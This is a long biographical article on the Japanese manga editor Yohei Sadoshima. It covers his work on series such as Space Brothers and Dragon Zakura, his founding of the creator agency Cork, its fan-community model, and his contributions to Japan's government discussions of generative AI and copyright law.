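# Yohei Sadoshima: manga editor, founder of Cork and adviser on Japan's AI policy

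## Editing manga at Kodansha, 2002 to 2012

Yohei Sadoshima (佐渡島庸平) is a Japanese editor who worked on manga for ten years at Kodansha, one of Japan's largest publishers, then left in 2012 to found Cork, an agency for manga artists and novelists. Since May 2023 he has sat on the Japanese government's expert bodies on AI. Generative AI, which is trained on large amounts of existing work, can now imitate what manga artists do, and he speaks on those bodies from the experience of people who make manga.

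### How a manga series gets made

Sadoshima joined Kodansha in 2002 and worked on Morning, its weekly magazine for adult readers. Such magazines run many series at once, usually one chapter of each per issue, and the publisher later collects each series into paperback volumes. Most readers of a hit series come to it through the volumes. Morning's circulation was higher in Sadoshima's day, but by the summer of 2026 it was about 64,000. By then, the magazine's astronaut series *Space Brothers* had passed 35 million copies over 46 volumes, or roughly 760,000 a volume.

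The artist draws, usually with assistants, and the editor works on nearly everything else. In *ときめく漫画作りのために*, an editor at the girls' monthly Bessatsu Margaret says the editor and artist first discuss the story. The artist then sends in a "name" (ネーム), a rough storyboard with the plot and simple drawings, and the two argue over it before the artist starts on finished pages. Newcomers begin with one-off stories, and if readers like one, the magazine may consider a series. Kazuhiko Torishima, who edited *Dragon Ball*, told Keio University that new artists tend to produce copies of manga they already like, and that only repeated failed drafts bring out anything original.

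Once a series is running, the editor helps with research, holds the artist to the weekly deadline and looks for ways to publicise the volumes. Sadoshima compares the job to a film producer's, and told Nakamura (2025), in *Gachon to the Headmaster Mr.Yohei Sadoshima*, that he was an editor who acted like an American producer. He said that editors outside Japan simply make books and magazines, and that Korea and China, where manga is popular, are still working out how to train Japanese-style editors.

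### Dragon Zakura

Norifusa Mita's *Dragon Zakura* (ドラゴン桜) began in Morning in July 2003, when Sadoshima had been at the company for little more than a year. Its hero, Kenji Sakuragi, is a former delinquent turned lawyer who takes on a failing private high school. He decides that the fastest way to save it is to get pupils into the University of Tokyo, which has the hardest entrance exam in the country. He starts with a class of two and aims, according to the synopsis on Cork's *Dragon Zakura* page, for a hundred passes in five years. The teachers he hires show the pupils how to study and take tests, so readers preparing for exams can use the manga as a study guide.

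Kodansha published an official companion study book, *A Textbook for 16-Year-Olds*, which *Makoto Tanijiri* (Tanijiri, 2015) lists among the titles Sadoshima edited. It presumably reached some parents and pupils who would never have picked up Morning. The broadcaster TBS aired a television drama in 2005, while the manga was still running, and that must have reached many more people.

The series ended in June 2007 after 21 volumes. It had won the Kodansha Manga Award in 2005 and an Excellence Award at the Japan Media Arts Festival. A Korean drama adaptation aired in 2010 and, according to Cork's *Norifusa Mita* page, drew a 20% audience rating and was shown in more than ten countries. Mita published a sequel, *Dragon Zakura 2*, from 2018 to 2021, and TBS aired its second drama adaptation in 2021. Cork now reports sales of over eight million copies, up from the six million a newspaper reported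 in 2013.

In the citation on the Japan Media Arts Festival's *DRAGON ZAKURA* page, the jurors called the manga's theme not new and its composition "somewhat orthodox", and they acknowledged criticism of the drawing. They gave it the prize because Mita told the story with so much conviction that these weaknesses didn't matter. Sadoshima may have contributed to the story, which is the part of a manga that an editor can most easily affect, but the credit he gets for the series is general. His company, Cork, lists *Dragon Zakura* among the works he was "in charge of", which doesn't show how many of the ideas were his and how many were Mita's.

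### Space Brothers

More is known about the origins of *Space Brothers* (宇宙兄弟), because its artist, Chuya Koyama, has discussed them. The story opens in 2006, when Mutta Namba and his younger brother Hibito see a UFO and promise each other that they will become astronauts. Nineteen years later, Hibito is about to be the first Japanese person on the Moon and Mutta has lost his job. Mutta then gets a letter from JAXA, the Japanese space agency, accepting him for its astronaut tests. According to Cork's synopsis, Hibito had applied on his behalf.

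Koyama said in Kodansha Comics' *Creator Interview* that he had shown his early work to several editors, and one from Kodansha found it interesting. Together they produced *GGG*, a short story that won a prize in the company's Manga Open contest. His next piece won the grand prize a year later, and in 2006 he began a ski-jumping series in Morning. When he and an editor were looking for his next idea, the editor suggested outer space. Koyama knew little about it and expected readers to compare him with *Planetes* and *Moonlight Mile*, two space manga that were already hits. He still agreed quickly, partly because the first character of his given name, 宙, means "space" and he liked the joke.

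Koyama names neither editor. Cork says Sadoshima was in charge of the series, so he was probably the one who said "space". Koyama also credits Makio Mukai's memoir about his wife's wish to go into space, which he drew on for Mutta's personality. Koyama is an only child, so he asked his friends and editors what having a brother was like.

Sadoshima's own account of his contribution is much more specific. He gave it in June 2026 at a launch event for his latest book, which the community-software company OSIRO hosted and wrote up. The setting was friendly, as Murotani's *四角大輔(オシロ共同創業者)× 佐渡島庸平(コルク代表兼オシロ取締役)対談* identifies Sadoshima as a director of OSIRO. When the phrase "We are Space Brothers" was taking shape in the story, he told Koyama that if that line alone could make readers weep, the series would be a first-rate work that people would remember. He says Koyama took this to heart and wrote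 such a scene.

Koyama describes a looser process. In Linternaute's interview *Rencontre avec Chuya Koyama, le mangaka qui a lancé le Japon* (November 2026), he says he never knew exactly where the story was going and let his characters lead him from chapter to chapter. Both accounts can be true, because Sadoshima named an effect he wanted the line to have on readers and left Koyama to find a plot that would produce it.

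The realism of the series brought it publicity that few manga get. Koyama visited NASA and JAXA and had specialists check his scenes. JAXA later held an exhibition at its Tsukuba Space Center that placed panels from the manga beside the buildings he had drawn, and Yamaguchi Prefecture used the characters in an eight-page environmental reader. An animated series of 99 episodes started in April 2012 and a live-action film opened that May, a few months before Sadoshima left Kodansha.

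*Space Brothers* ran from 6 December 2007 to 11 June 2026, and its 46th and last volume came out on 22 July. On the day of the final chapter, Kodansha announced another stunt in *【人類初】 地上から400km離れた宇宙で漫画を描く* (2026). A robot arm aboard the International Space Station would draw an extra chapter, numbered 425.5, by repeating movements recorded from Koyama's hand. Cork is one of the partners in the project.

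The series won the Shogakukan and Kodansha manga awards in 2011 and the readers' prize of the Tezuka Osamu Cultural Prize in 2014. An asteroid is named after Koyama. Circulation was 24 million in March 2020, according to Yamaguchi Prefecture, and over 35 million in June 2026, so nearly a third of the copies date from the last six years. Sadoshima was at Kodansha for less than five of the eighteen and a half years that the series ran. He helped start it and then stayed with Koyama as his agent, but much of its success came after he left the magazine.

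### Vagabond, Hataraki Man and the novelists

Sadoshima was one of the editors of *Vagabond*, the title profiles of him usually put first, but he did not launch it. Takehiko Inoue's manga about the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi began in Morning in 1998, four years before Sadoshima was hired. Hodgkins, in *Kodansha Ex-Editor Creates Agency with Sakuran, Space Brothers Authors*, accurately says he "has worked on" the manga. Nakamura overstates his role by saying he brought the series out.

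Sadoshima told the audience at the Osiro event that in his first year at Kodansha, when Musashi's great rival Sasaki Kojiro had just entered Inoue's manga, he gave Inoue his thoughts on how the story should end. He argued that as the two men became better with the sword, fewer people could understand what they saw. Only Kojiro could share that loneliness with Musashi. So when he killed Kojiro in their famous duel, Musashi would feel no joy at winning, only the loss of the one person who understood him.

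Inoue gave no clear answer. Later he drew a different fight, in which the swordsman Ito Ittosai defeats his own teacher and is overcome by loneliness, and Sadoshima was thrilled to recognise his idea in it. He may well be right, but the connection is his own inference, and an artist of Inoue's experience could have had the idea alone.

His other work at Morning included Moyoco Anno's *Hataraki Man*, about a woman who works too hard at a weekly magazine, and Kotaro Isaka's novel *Modern Times*. When he left, Anno, Isaka, Mita and Koyama all endorsed his new agency, which is perhaps the best evidence of what they thought of him. Hodgkins reports that the agency was to represent all four, but does not list Inoue.

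### Impressions instead of instructions

Sadoshima has explained his hits in two ways, about ten years apart. The earlier explanation is in his book *Our Hypotheses Create the World*, which Dentsu-ho reviewed in *Everything begins with a single hypothesis. Our Hypotheses Create the World* (2016). Most people, he argues, gather information before forming a hypothesis, which ties them to what has worked before. He starts with a hypothesis, drawing on his own values and things he has half noticed in daily life. Then he looks for information, rebuilds the hypothesis, acts on it and checks the result. Koyama works in a similar way, usually inventing a scene and then asking a specialist whether it could happen.

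He gave the second explanation in 2026 in *An Editor's Feedback* (編集者のフィードバック), which he drafted with an AI system from recorded interviews. He wrote it for his own staff. He told the Osiro audience that meetings between editors and authors at Cork had not got beyond the level of a school book report, and that he wanted a manual explaining what professional feedback is.

The central idea is that an editor should give an author a reader's impressions instead of verdicts or orders. PR Times' *Legendary Editor Yohei Sadoshima's 'Editor's Feedback' Receives Immediate Reprint* (2026), an automated English summary of the publisher's announcement, lists four kinds of impression: a summary of the work, what the editor felt, a reading of the author's intent, and the work's place in the market. Sadoshima's remarks to Inoue and Koyama did not tell them what to draw. The remark to Inoue about loneliness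 seems to belong under intent. The one to Koyama is harder to place, though telling an artist what would make his series first-rate comes close to placing the work in the market.

Sadoshima's training at Morning was different. He calls the manner of its editors in his day "strong style". People who had not proven their ability had no say, and they listened to their seniors and tried to move up. So many hopefuls brought in work that an editor could, without harming the magazine, tell most of them their manga was boring and keep the one in a hundred who was tough enough to return with something better. At Cork he works with a small number of people for years. He says the old manner has stopped working entirely there, because blunt criticism can hurt people so much that they stop talking to the editor. He learned the same thing from raising children, who ignored correct advice until he found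 a way of speaking that made them want to listen.

Part of Sadoshima's method is knowing the other person. He used to question authors so insistently that they shrank from him, and now he prefers small talk. He has also introduced a personality test for everyone at Cork to catch misunderstandings over ordinary words. He gives the example of a manager who wants a job due in ten days done "as soon as possible", meaning tomorrow or the day after. A subordinate who likes firm rules may take this to mean day nine, deliver it then, and be baffled when the manager is angry.

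When asked what human editors will still be needed for once AI gives good advice, Sadoshima named the ability to like someone and keep liking them. He said anyone can get excited about a brilliant first submission, but the next good manuscript may take two or three years, and somebody has to stay interested in the author until then.

It is hard to judge how far the method explains the hits. Sadoshima told the *Vagabond* and *Space Brothers* stories when asked for the best impressions he had ever given, so he picked these successes himself, and he must have made many other remarks to artists that led nowhere. Koyama does confirm the general picture, saying that an editor's suggestion led him to the subject that made his name.

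## Founding Cork: an agency for authors and their readers

Sadoshima left Kodansha on 30 September 2012, and Cork says it was established the next day, 1 October. The November date also given for its founding refers to the launch. Hodgkins reported within days of his departure that the agency would officially open in late November.

Two more novelists, Kazushige Abe and Nao-Cola Yamazaki, backed the agency alongside Anno, Koyama, Mita and Isaka, and Cork was to represent all six. Anno drew her own version of the company's logo for the occasion. Sadoshima had made his name in manga, but three of the six were novelists, and his co-founder and vice-president, Ryosuke Saegusa, came from the literary side of Kodansha. According to Granta's *Ryosuke Saegusa*, he had edited books there and became editor of the magazine Gunzo in 2008.

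### Why he left

Sadoshima had no complaint about Kodansha as an employer. He told Nakamura that publishers are good companies that treat their staff well, but that people inside them cannot feel society changing. Publishing and television strongly influenced what Japanese people thought about, but were tiny industries next to the big American internet companies. He expected that the kind of work the whole country used to know would soon reach only a few people. The internet was changing distribution, communities and the cost of connecting people, and he wanted to see that first-hand.

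He gave these reasons at least seven years later, after the pandemic had begun, so they may be tidier than his thinking was in 2012. He also admitted that he had started Cork thinking he might compete with the founders of Kodansha and Shogakukan, another of Japan's biggest publishers, "but it wasn't that easy".

Cork explains its purpose in more commercial terms, by comparing books to wine. A cork protects a bottle on its way to other countries and later generations, and the agency wants to do the same for books. People choose books much as they choose wine, by when, where and by whom they were made, but wine prices vary accordingly and book prices hardly do. Cork thinks this holds back the market. A volume of manga costs the same for a mildly curious reader as for one who has followed the artist for ten years, and if there is nothing else to buy, the second reader's enthusiasm earns the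 artist nothing extra. Cork proposes to fix this by connecting creators directly with their fans, and much of what it has tried since follows from that idea.

### An editor who works for the author

In Japan, the publisher usually employs the editor, who helps the artist with the story, argues for it inside the magazine and represents the company that will print and sell it. This works well enough while everybody wants the same thing, but it is more awkward when the artist wants better terms or wants to do something with the work that the publisher has no interest in.

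At Cork, the editor works for the author. The author signs an agency contract, and a Cork editor helps develop the work, as a magazine editor would. A publisher or website then runs it, and Cork manages the rights across media and countries as the exclusive representative of the titles in its catalogue. The Government of Japan's *Generative AI and manga* (2024) lists Cork's services as editing, making e-books, managing copyrights, running fan communities and social media, and planning and selling character merchandise. Cork has placed works in China, Taiwan, Korea, France, Italy and Germany.

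A creator agency makes its money by taking a share of what its authors' work earns. Cork does not give its percentage in its company profile. Taking a share gives Cork a reason to sell the same story in many forms that a magazine editor need not think about. It also gives Cork a reason to focus on authors who already sell, which is a problem for anyone hoping that agencies will look after newcomers.

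Novelists in Britain and the United States have used agents for more than a century, so Nakamura is wrong to call Cork's model one that had never existed anywhere in the world. Tanijiri, announcing a talk by Sadoshima in 2013, wrote more cautiously that Cork "may well be the first company" to take on the role of author's agent. Cork is more unusual in that it does the close story editing of a manga magazine and also runs the fan club and the shop.

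In an interview with the craft producer Hirotoshi Maruwaka, written up by Kase (2015) in *Hirotoshi Maruwaka's "Travel Monogatari"*, Sadoshima said that young applicants to Cork disappointed him by their lack of love for books and reverence for authors, and hardly ever by their abilities. He said this was itself a lack of ability in his trade, because authors listen to which other works a visitor admires and stop trusting the visitor if the combination makes no sense to them.

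### Space Brothers after 2012

*Space Brothers* shows how an agency and a publisher can share a series. Kodansha continued to run it in Morning and publish the volumes, while Koyama signed an agency contract with Cork. ad:tech tokyo's *Yohei Sadoshima*, a speaker profile, lists the series among those Sadoshima was editing at his new company. He therefore kept editing it after changing employers, although someone at Morning presumably still had to oversee each chapter's publication. Cork also worked on the animated film *Space Brothers #0* (2014). Anime News Network's *Cork*, an entry in a user-edited encyclopedia, credits the company with planning assistance and production.

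Cork's other task was to bring fans together, and Sadoshima proposed doing this at FabCafe Tokyo, a café with laser cutters and 3D printers for its customers. FabCafe's *A Space Brothers campaign to promote the fan community* (2019) describes the three campaigns that followed, which ran for twelve days in August 2015, nearly six weeks in early 2017 and three weeks in spring 2018. Visitors printed tote bags, cut their own stamps and ate dishes from the manga. Seven teams of designers made goods sold only during the campaign, including a radio-controlled buggy. Fans held readings of new chapters, and the software company Autodesk supplied a virtual tour of the Apollo 11 command module with hidden messages for *Space Brothers* readers.

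FabCafe reports more than 5,000 visitors for every month of the campaigns. That is a good number for a café, though very small compared with the 20 million copies the manga had sold by then. But someone who crosses Tokyo to embroider a character on a bag will probably spend more on *Space Brothers* that day than the price of a volume, and Cork thought the book trade was missing this spending.

Some of the fans' goodwill went to the Serika Fund, which supports the search for a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. In the manga, the astronaut Serika Ito looks for such a treatment. Cork's chief operating officer, Kris Kurokawa, represents the fund.

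### Living from a small number of readers

Sadoshima set out the general case for fan communities in the conversation with Daisuke Yosumi that Murotani wrote up. Yosumi is a former record producer and a co-founder of OSIRO. A manga artist could once become known only through a series in a big weekly. Sadoshima compares this to a fashion designer having to rent space in a department store because the shoppers are there. The internet lets artists do the equivalent of opening their own shop on the street, where everything can be to their taste.

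Unknown authors struggle to attract readers online. An established author can open a social media account and gain many followers at once, but for an unknown one, Sadoshima says, it is like opening a shop on a remote island. His solution is to begin with 20 or 30 people in a closed community and let them get to know the author well. Their enthusiasm spreads to 100 or 200 others, and then to 1,000 or 2,000. Members stay because they get material that nobody else does, such as a sketch a manga artist made while drunk. Yosumi added that members' fees help support the artist's work.

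Sadoshima developed the idea in *We Are Lonely, But Not Alone* (2018), whose Japanese subtitle describes the community as a sustainable economic sphere. In the book he calls communities a "prescription" for modern loneliness, so members are supposed to get something besides access to an author. According to OSIRO, he said at the 2026 launch event that he had written it to convince people inside his own company that the publishing business had to shift towards fan communities. He wrote *Our Hypotheses Create the World* for a similar reason, to explain Cork's philosophy to its employees. He says he writes books to put into words whatever he needs at the time, not for the money.

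An author needs many members to live this way. If each pays 1,000 yen a month, thirty members bring in 360,000 yen a year, which is too little to live on, while a thousand bring in 12 million, a decent living even after costs. The model therefore depends on growing from thirty members to a thousand, and *Space Brothers* is poor evidence that an author can do that. Its fans had found the series through Kodansha, years of weekly chapters, a television series and a film. Cork showed that it could do more with an audience that a publisher had already built, but starting from thirty people is much harder.

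He also has a stake in the answer. Cork invested in OSIRO, whose software runs communities of this kind, and formed an alliance with it in April 2016. Cork also supplied office space and staff, and OSIRO lists Sadoshima as a non-executive director. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and he seems to have believed it before he had that stake. He told OSIRO's president, Hirokazu Sugiyama, that he already wanted to build communities at Cork when he heard the plan for the company, and that he agreed with all of it.

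In that conversation, which OSIRO published around 2023, he spoke fairly openly about the difficulties. Outsiders seldom hear about a closed community, and those who do may find it frightening because they cannot see inside. New members do not know how to behave. The person in charge feels obliged to keep keen fans entertained, and will not last long without enjoying it too. This last difficulty seems serious for a manga artist with a chapter due every week.

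### Cork Lab

In 2017 Sadoshima started his own experiment, Cork Lab, a membership community for learning how to start a community, make people feel safe in it, get them excited and measure whether it is growing. Some members manage communities elsewhere. He led it for about the first six months, and then the members took over. By 2023 they did nearly everything, from running regular meetings to recruiting.

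The members value openness with one another highly. Cork Lab is meant to be a place apart from family and work, where nobody has a competing interest and nobody will reject what you say. Members praise each other for taking a "sacred step", which can be as small as chairing a meeting for the first time. Sadoshima would like to hand them the revenue as well as the work, but he concedes that few want to be responsible for money.

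Cork Lab has lasted nine years, so Sadoshima can evidently keep a community going. But this is only weak evidence of whether fans will support a novelist or manga artist, because people join the lab to learn a skill and enjoy each other's company.

It has produced at least one book. *An Editor's Feedback* began with interviews of Sadoshima by an editor and a writer who belonged to Cork Lab. Then a member who was good with AI joined the project and fed the old interviews into a system, whose drafts were so accurate that the team stopped using the writer. For about a year, the AI proposed chapters and subheadings, Sadoshima answered aloud, and the recordings were fed back into the system. He found the result hard to correct. He can spot a human writer's mistakes at once, but the AI's sentences were correct but slightly different from what he wanted to say, and he felt they were close to swallowing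 him up.

### New artists and manga for companies

Cork tries to develop newcomers. Its site Cork Books sets questions for people to answer with a comic, and its in-house group of artists, Cork Studio, makes manga mostly for screens. According to Cork's 2021 brochure for corporate clients, the studio's work included Fumu Tsunoda's *Risako's Rules* and Kenji Yajima's *Koppe-kun*, which ran on the app LINE Manga. The web magazine cakes carried *Tyrano Bucho*, about a melancholy office worker in his fifties drawn as a tyrannosaurus, and the business-news service NewsPicks had a series about a woman who learns to read company accounts and sets out to start a business. One artist, Yokose, had worked on a project with the rental-housing service OYO LIFE to train young manga artists.

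These are all other people's platforms. In Sadoshima's terms, they are newer department stores, and Cork's unknown artists needed them just as his generation of artists at Kodansha had needed Morning.

Cork could also use one author's work to give another a start. It represents the novelist Keiichiro Hirano, whose *The End of the Matinee* had sold more than 500,000 copies. The Cork Studio artist Horipu drew the manga version. For *Reach*, a planned series about a Japanese entrepreneur who sold his company to Google, Cork divided the work. The entrepreneur Takashi Kato supplied the idea, Tsunoda wrote the series, Horipu drew it and a fourth person coloured it. A weekly magazine normally expects one artist, with assistants, to be responsible for nearly all of that.

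The brochure, however, advertised manga about the clients themselves. Cork's artists had drawn a manga for the software firm Avant's annual report about how its president started his business, and another advertising a luxury credit card. The process resembled a magazine's, except that the client acted as the editor. The client filled in a form and gave an interview, Cork picked an artist, and the client then approved the plot, the storyboard and the colour pages. The basic terms allowed one round of changes to the plot and one to the storyboard. At its quickest, the process took a month to a month and a half.

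The contract lasts two years, and renewing it costs half the original fee. Cork and the artist keep the copyright, so the client pays for permission to use the manga in agreed ways. This income is steadier than a share of an unknown artist's royalties, and it presumably helps young artists keep drawing until one of their own stories succeeds.

### The company today

Cork is still a private company, with capital of five million yen. Its capital is a poor measure of how much business it does, and its profile gives neither revenue nor staff numbers. Sadoshima handed over the presidency at some point and became chairman. Cork's undated English profile lists Kousuke Shindo, who was also an executive producer at Yoshimoto Creative Agency, as president. By 2021 Sadoshima was both chairman and president, and in June 2026 he was president and chief executive.

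That month he described much the same work as before: contracts with well-known authors, editing, copyright and fan communities. The end of *Space Brothers* leaves Cork without the weekly series it had worked on since it was founded, though it can still sell the 46 volumes.

Sadoshima has been more critical of Cork than most people who write about it. He told Nakamura that revolutionary changes were coming from the IT industry, and that Cork would never change society unless he got rid of his fixed ideas. By 2026 he had become less ambitious. He told the audience at the launch that in his twenties and thirties he had badly wanted to change the world. Now in his forties, he thought that changing it a little would not mean much, and he cared more about being on comfortable terms with the people around him and passing on what earlier generations had left him.

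## Copyright and generative AI: his part in the debate of 2023 and 2024

The Japanese government brought Sadoshima into AI policy in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made the technology famous. Its AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) first met on 11 May at the prime minister's office, with Prime Minister Fumio Kishida present. The Cabinet Office's (内閣府) *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿* lists eight outside experts. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the council. The other members were three academics, a lawyer, two people who ran technology companies or laboratories, and Sadoshima, the only one who ran a creator agency.

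内閣府's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) summarizes the forty-minute meeting without naming the expert who made each comment. One expert said AI could not yet replace creators but was sharply cutting their working hours and giving them far more room to improve their work. The speaker could not tell whether this would help Japanese creators or let people in other countries, who have the same tools, overtake them.

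This was probably Sadoshima, because the comments seem to follow the order of the membership list and this one comes where his would. The previous speaker was attending a conference in San Francisco, which fits Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's research company. The next had taken a company public eighteen years earlier, which fits Kunihiro Tanaka of Sakura Internet. This is still an inference, and there is better evidence of Sadoshima's views from the Cabinet Office's Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era, which he also joined that year. It first met in October 2023, and its minutes name every speaker.

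### How image generators learn, and what Article 30-4 allows

At the study group's second meeting, the start-up AI Picasso explained how generative AI makes pictures, according to 内閣府's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第２回）* (2023). A developer first trains a general model on hundreds of millions of images, each paired with a text description. When a user asks for a picture of a cat, the model starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a cat appears, rather than cutting pieces out of old pictures and pasting them together.

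Fine-tuning comes afterwards and needs much less material. With tens of thousands of extra images, a developer can specialise the general model in one style or character. AI Picasso had done this with Takashi Mifune, whose free Irasutoya clip art is used by companies, schools and town halls across Japan. He supplied the pictures, users pay to generate new ones in his style, and the company shares the money with him.

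AI Picasso had Mifune's agreement, but Japanese law often lets developers train AI on works without asking. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows anyone to use a work without permission if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Unlike a reader, a company that runs a manga through a computer to extract patterns does not enjoy it in this sense, even if it does so for profit.

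The permission does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, considering the type of work, what the work is for and how the developer uses it. The usual example is a developer taking a database that is sold for data analysis. The permission also does not apply if enjoyment of the work is one of several purposes. By January 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, was proposing to treat some fine-tuning as having that purpose. 内閣府's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第５回）* (2024) describes the case the agency had in mind, in which a developer trains a model on a small set of works so that its output will strongly reflect their creative expression.

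Article 30-4 also does not give anyone the right to publish whatever the model produces. If a picture resembles a protected work and derives from it, the ordinary rules on infringement apply. But copyright does not cover a general style. A company could normally train a general model on *Space Brothers* without asking Chuya Koyama, and its customers could make pictures that looked vaguely like his, but they would need permission to publish new drawings of Mutta Namba. These rules offer little help to artists who fear that a machine will flood the market with work in their style.

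### His statement of 4 October 2023

Sadoshima arrived partway through the study group's first meeting and spoke last. According to 内閣府's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第１回）* (2023), he began by saying that people who accuse AI of infringing copyright are mostly thinking of someone typing a description and getting a finished illustration. He expected such pictures to lose their commercial value and influence as AI became common, until they were much like today's fan art.

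He is probably right about the price of the pictures, since few people will pay for something they can make in seconds. But a company can still profit by using such pictures to sell something else. Two weeks later Kiyoshi Shin, the group's specialist on games, showed the members an advertising campaign that a Singapore company had run on X for its image-generation app. Its animations showed two women who looked very much like Tatsumaki and Fubuki from the manga *One-Punch Man*, and they had been seen about three million times. The company was using the characters' popularity to sell its app. Shin thought existing law could deal with this case, though he had heard that creators find it very hard to sue.

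Sadoshima said that professionals use AI differently. A person makes something, an AI tool improves it, and the person corrects the result and passes it to a different tool. Cork was trying this out, and he had gone to meet creators who were doing the same. At Cork, he said, work of a quality that used to take about a month, and was therefore impossible in a weekly series, might now take a week, though the tools did not let an artist finish a weekly chapter in a day. He concluded that people were wrong to assume that work made with AI is less creative.

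The example would matter a great deal to a magazine like Morning, where deadlines limit how much an artist can put into a chapter. But he offered it only as a possibility and did not name the series or the artist. The example also doesn't answer the main complaint about training, because an artist can use a tool with skill and originality even if the company that built it should have paid for the material it used.

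He then turned to creators in their teens, who make and publish things every day with their phones and other tools. Some of them, he said, suddenly face accusations of copyright infringement and take down all their work. He thought their sense of what is normal differed completely from his own generation's, and that the rules should therefore help people who will create with AI, as well as settle what developers may learn from existing creators. As AI systems learned increasingly from each other's output, he expected the discussion to return to what creativity is and what copyright is for. Koji Okumura, a law professor who had spoken just before him, had made a similar point.

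Sadoshima did not say what the young creators had copied, or whether their accusers were right. If they had used somebody else's character, that would not be lawful just because everyone their age does it. His stronger point is that a teenager without a lawyer will give in to an accusation whether or not it is justified, so vague rules harm beginners most.

His sample of creators was also skewed towards supporters of AI, because he had sought out those who use it. Masaaki Fukuda, who had worked on generative AI since 2017, told the same meeting that individual creators were divided. Some used the tools eagerly, while others disliked companies training AI on their published work without permission.

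### Paying musicians

The chair announced that Sadoshima would miss the second meeting, on 18 October, but he attended and questioned JASRAC, the society that collects royalties for Japanese composers and lyricists. JASRAC wanted creators to have a say in whether AI companies could train on their work. It also wanted developers to keep and disclose records of their training material, because a composer who cannot see what a model was trained on can hardly prove that a song derives from hers. JASRAC suggested that if the material included her song, the law could presume that the output derived from it.

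Sadoshima, whose agency also represented one musician, thanked JASRAC for thinking about how to share AI revenue with creators, but said that sharing it might open a "Pandora's box". It would require a way to judge which earlier works a new one relied on. People could then apply the same method to songs written by humans, and would find such reliance everywhere. He said that new creators are often heavily influenced by one predecessor, and that an agency like his spends decades helping them become original.

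This worry comes directly from his work as an editor. Beginners in manga also tend to copy what they love, and an accurate tool for detecting influence would be very bad for them. But the worry applies only to some ways of sharing revenue. JASRAC's representative replied that the society would license music for training and distribute the fees according to what developers had used. That requires a list of the songs used in training, but no decision about which of them influenced a particular output.

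His second question was about the opposite danger. If a very original musician refuses to let AI companies use her work, an unscrupulous engineer could still get a system to produce music just like hers that stops short of infringement, and the income could go to him. Sadoshima asked whether any country had a technical way to prevent this, and JASRAC knew of none. The problem is a fair one, but hard to solve without some of the protection against imitation that his first question warned about.

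### The newspapers' front door

Sadoshima again joined partway through the third meeting, on 7 November. There the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association presented the strongest case against Article 30-4 that he is known to have answered. Its members complained that the article left them unable to refuse the use of their work for AI training. They could add a robots.txt file to their websites asking automated collectors not to copy them, but compliance was voluntary, and the file did not cover copies of their reporting on other sites. The association wanted parliament to amend the article eventually. Meanwhile, it argued that training on news already fell outside what the article permitted, because newspapers sell their archives for data analysis and free copying would damage that market.

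内閣府's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第３回）* (2023) records that the association showed an answer from Microsoft's Bing search service that matched much of a Yomiuri Shimbun article. The copyright lawyer Kensaku Fukui pointed out that Bing had probably found the article by searching and then summarised it. This would come under Article 47-5, which allows small excerpts in search results, and would not be a case of training. The newspapers accepted this, but Fukuyama, representing the Asahi Shimbun, said that taking their work for training was a separate wrong. He said that dozens of people might have worked on what the AI companies took and that it was already for sale, and he asked the companies to buy it instead of taking it.

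Sadoshima called the newspapers' argument reasonable as things stood. He said Cork, which made manga and novels, would also be in trouble if AI systems learned from its works and produced similar ones. But he wanted rules that would last longer than six months or a year. He expected that in five or ten years there would be many accurately fine-tuned models, a large share of them held by individuals. The newspapers might get Microsoft, Google or OpenAI to ask permission, but he did not see how they could get the same from everyone who altered a model at home and trained it on whatever they liked.

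Fukuyama called this perceptive and partly conceded the point. He had read that thousands or tens of thousands of small developers were already building services on the big companies' models. For now, newspapers would act against misuse when they found it, as the Nikkei had recently done with a supposed news site that combined its articles. But he thought regulating at the source, through law or something close to it, was most important.

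Fukuyama has the better argument on this point. Small users can fine-tune a model cheaply because someone else has already paid to train it. At the October meeting, Fukui had cited an estimate that retraining a large model would take several months and cost hundreds of millions to billions of yen, so only the largest companies could afford it. If those companies had to pay for news or respect a refusal, every service built on their models would start from material obtained on those terms, without anyone having to find the individual users.

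Sadoshima's objection does show that such a rule would be incomplete. Somebody who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on one artist's pages adds material that the original developer never handled. But Article 30-4 is also weakest as a defence in this case, especially if the person wants output that reproduces the artist's expression. The law can put one duty on the few companies that train general models and another on people who copy a particular artist, even if the second is enforced much less often. Publishers likewise pursue large pirate sites even though they cannot catch everyone who shares pirated manga.

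Fukuyama himself raised a more serious difficulty for the newspapers. Most large developers are American, and a Japanese law might have little effect on what they do abroad. He suggested looking at the European Union's data-protection law, which foreign companies have to follow when they handle Europeans' data. Okumura doubted that copyright, which works country by country, could easily be applied to foreign companies in the same way.

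### What copyright is for

Sadoshima gave his most general account of copyright to the Government of Japan magazine in spring 2024. He said that copyrights "serve to generate profit", and he does not see them mainly as a means of prohibition and protection. He expected the rules for managing them to change quickly and in many ways, so that an agent's value would depend on knowing how to handle many kinds of cases.

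One would expect an agent to think this way. Cork earns a share when somebody uses its authors' work and nothing when it blocks a use, so it has good reason to look for a deal. An author may also be better off licensing a new use than blocking it.

But people usually pay to use a work because its owner can otherwise refuse. The newspapers had articles ready to sell, and complained that AI companies had no need to buy what they could take for free. Viewing copyright as a source of income therefore gives some support to the newspapers' demand, though Sadoshima did not draw that conclusion. That view also hardly addresses the concerns of artists who would refuse to allow training on their work at any price. Japanese law protects more than authors' income. For instance, authors keep the right to object to changes in their work even after selling the copyright.

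### What the study group decided

By the fifth meeting, on 26 January 2024, the officials had a draft approach that combined law, technology and contracts. Developers might buy good data and filter out results too similar to protected works. Creators might supply their work for fine-tuning for payment, as Mifune had done, develop their own models, or block automated data collection. Under the draft, style remained outside copyright, but a person's voice could have some protection if it had commercial value.

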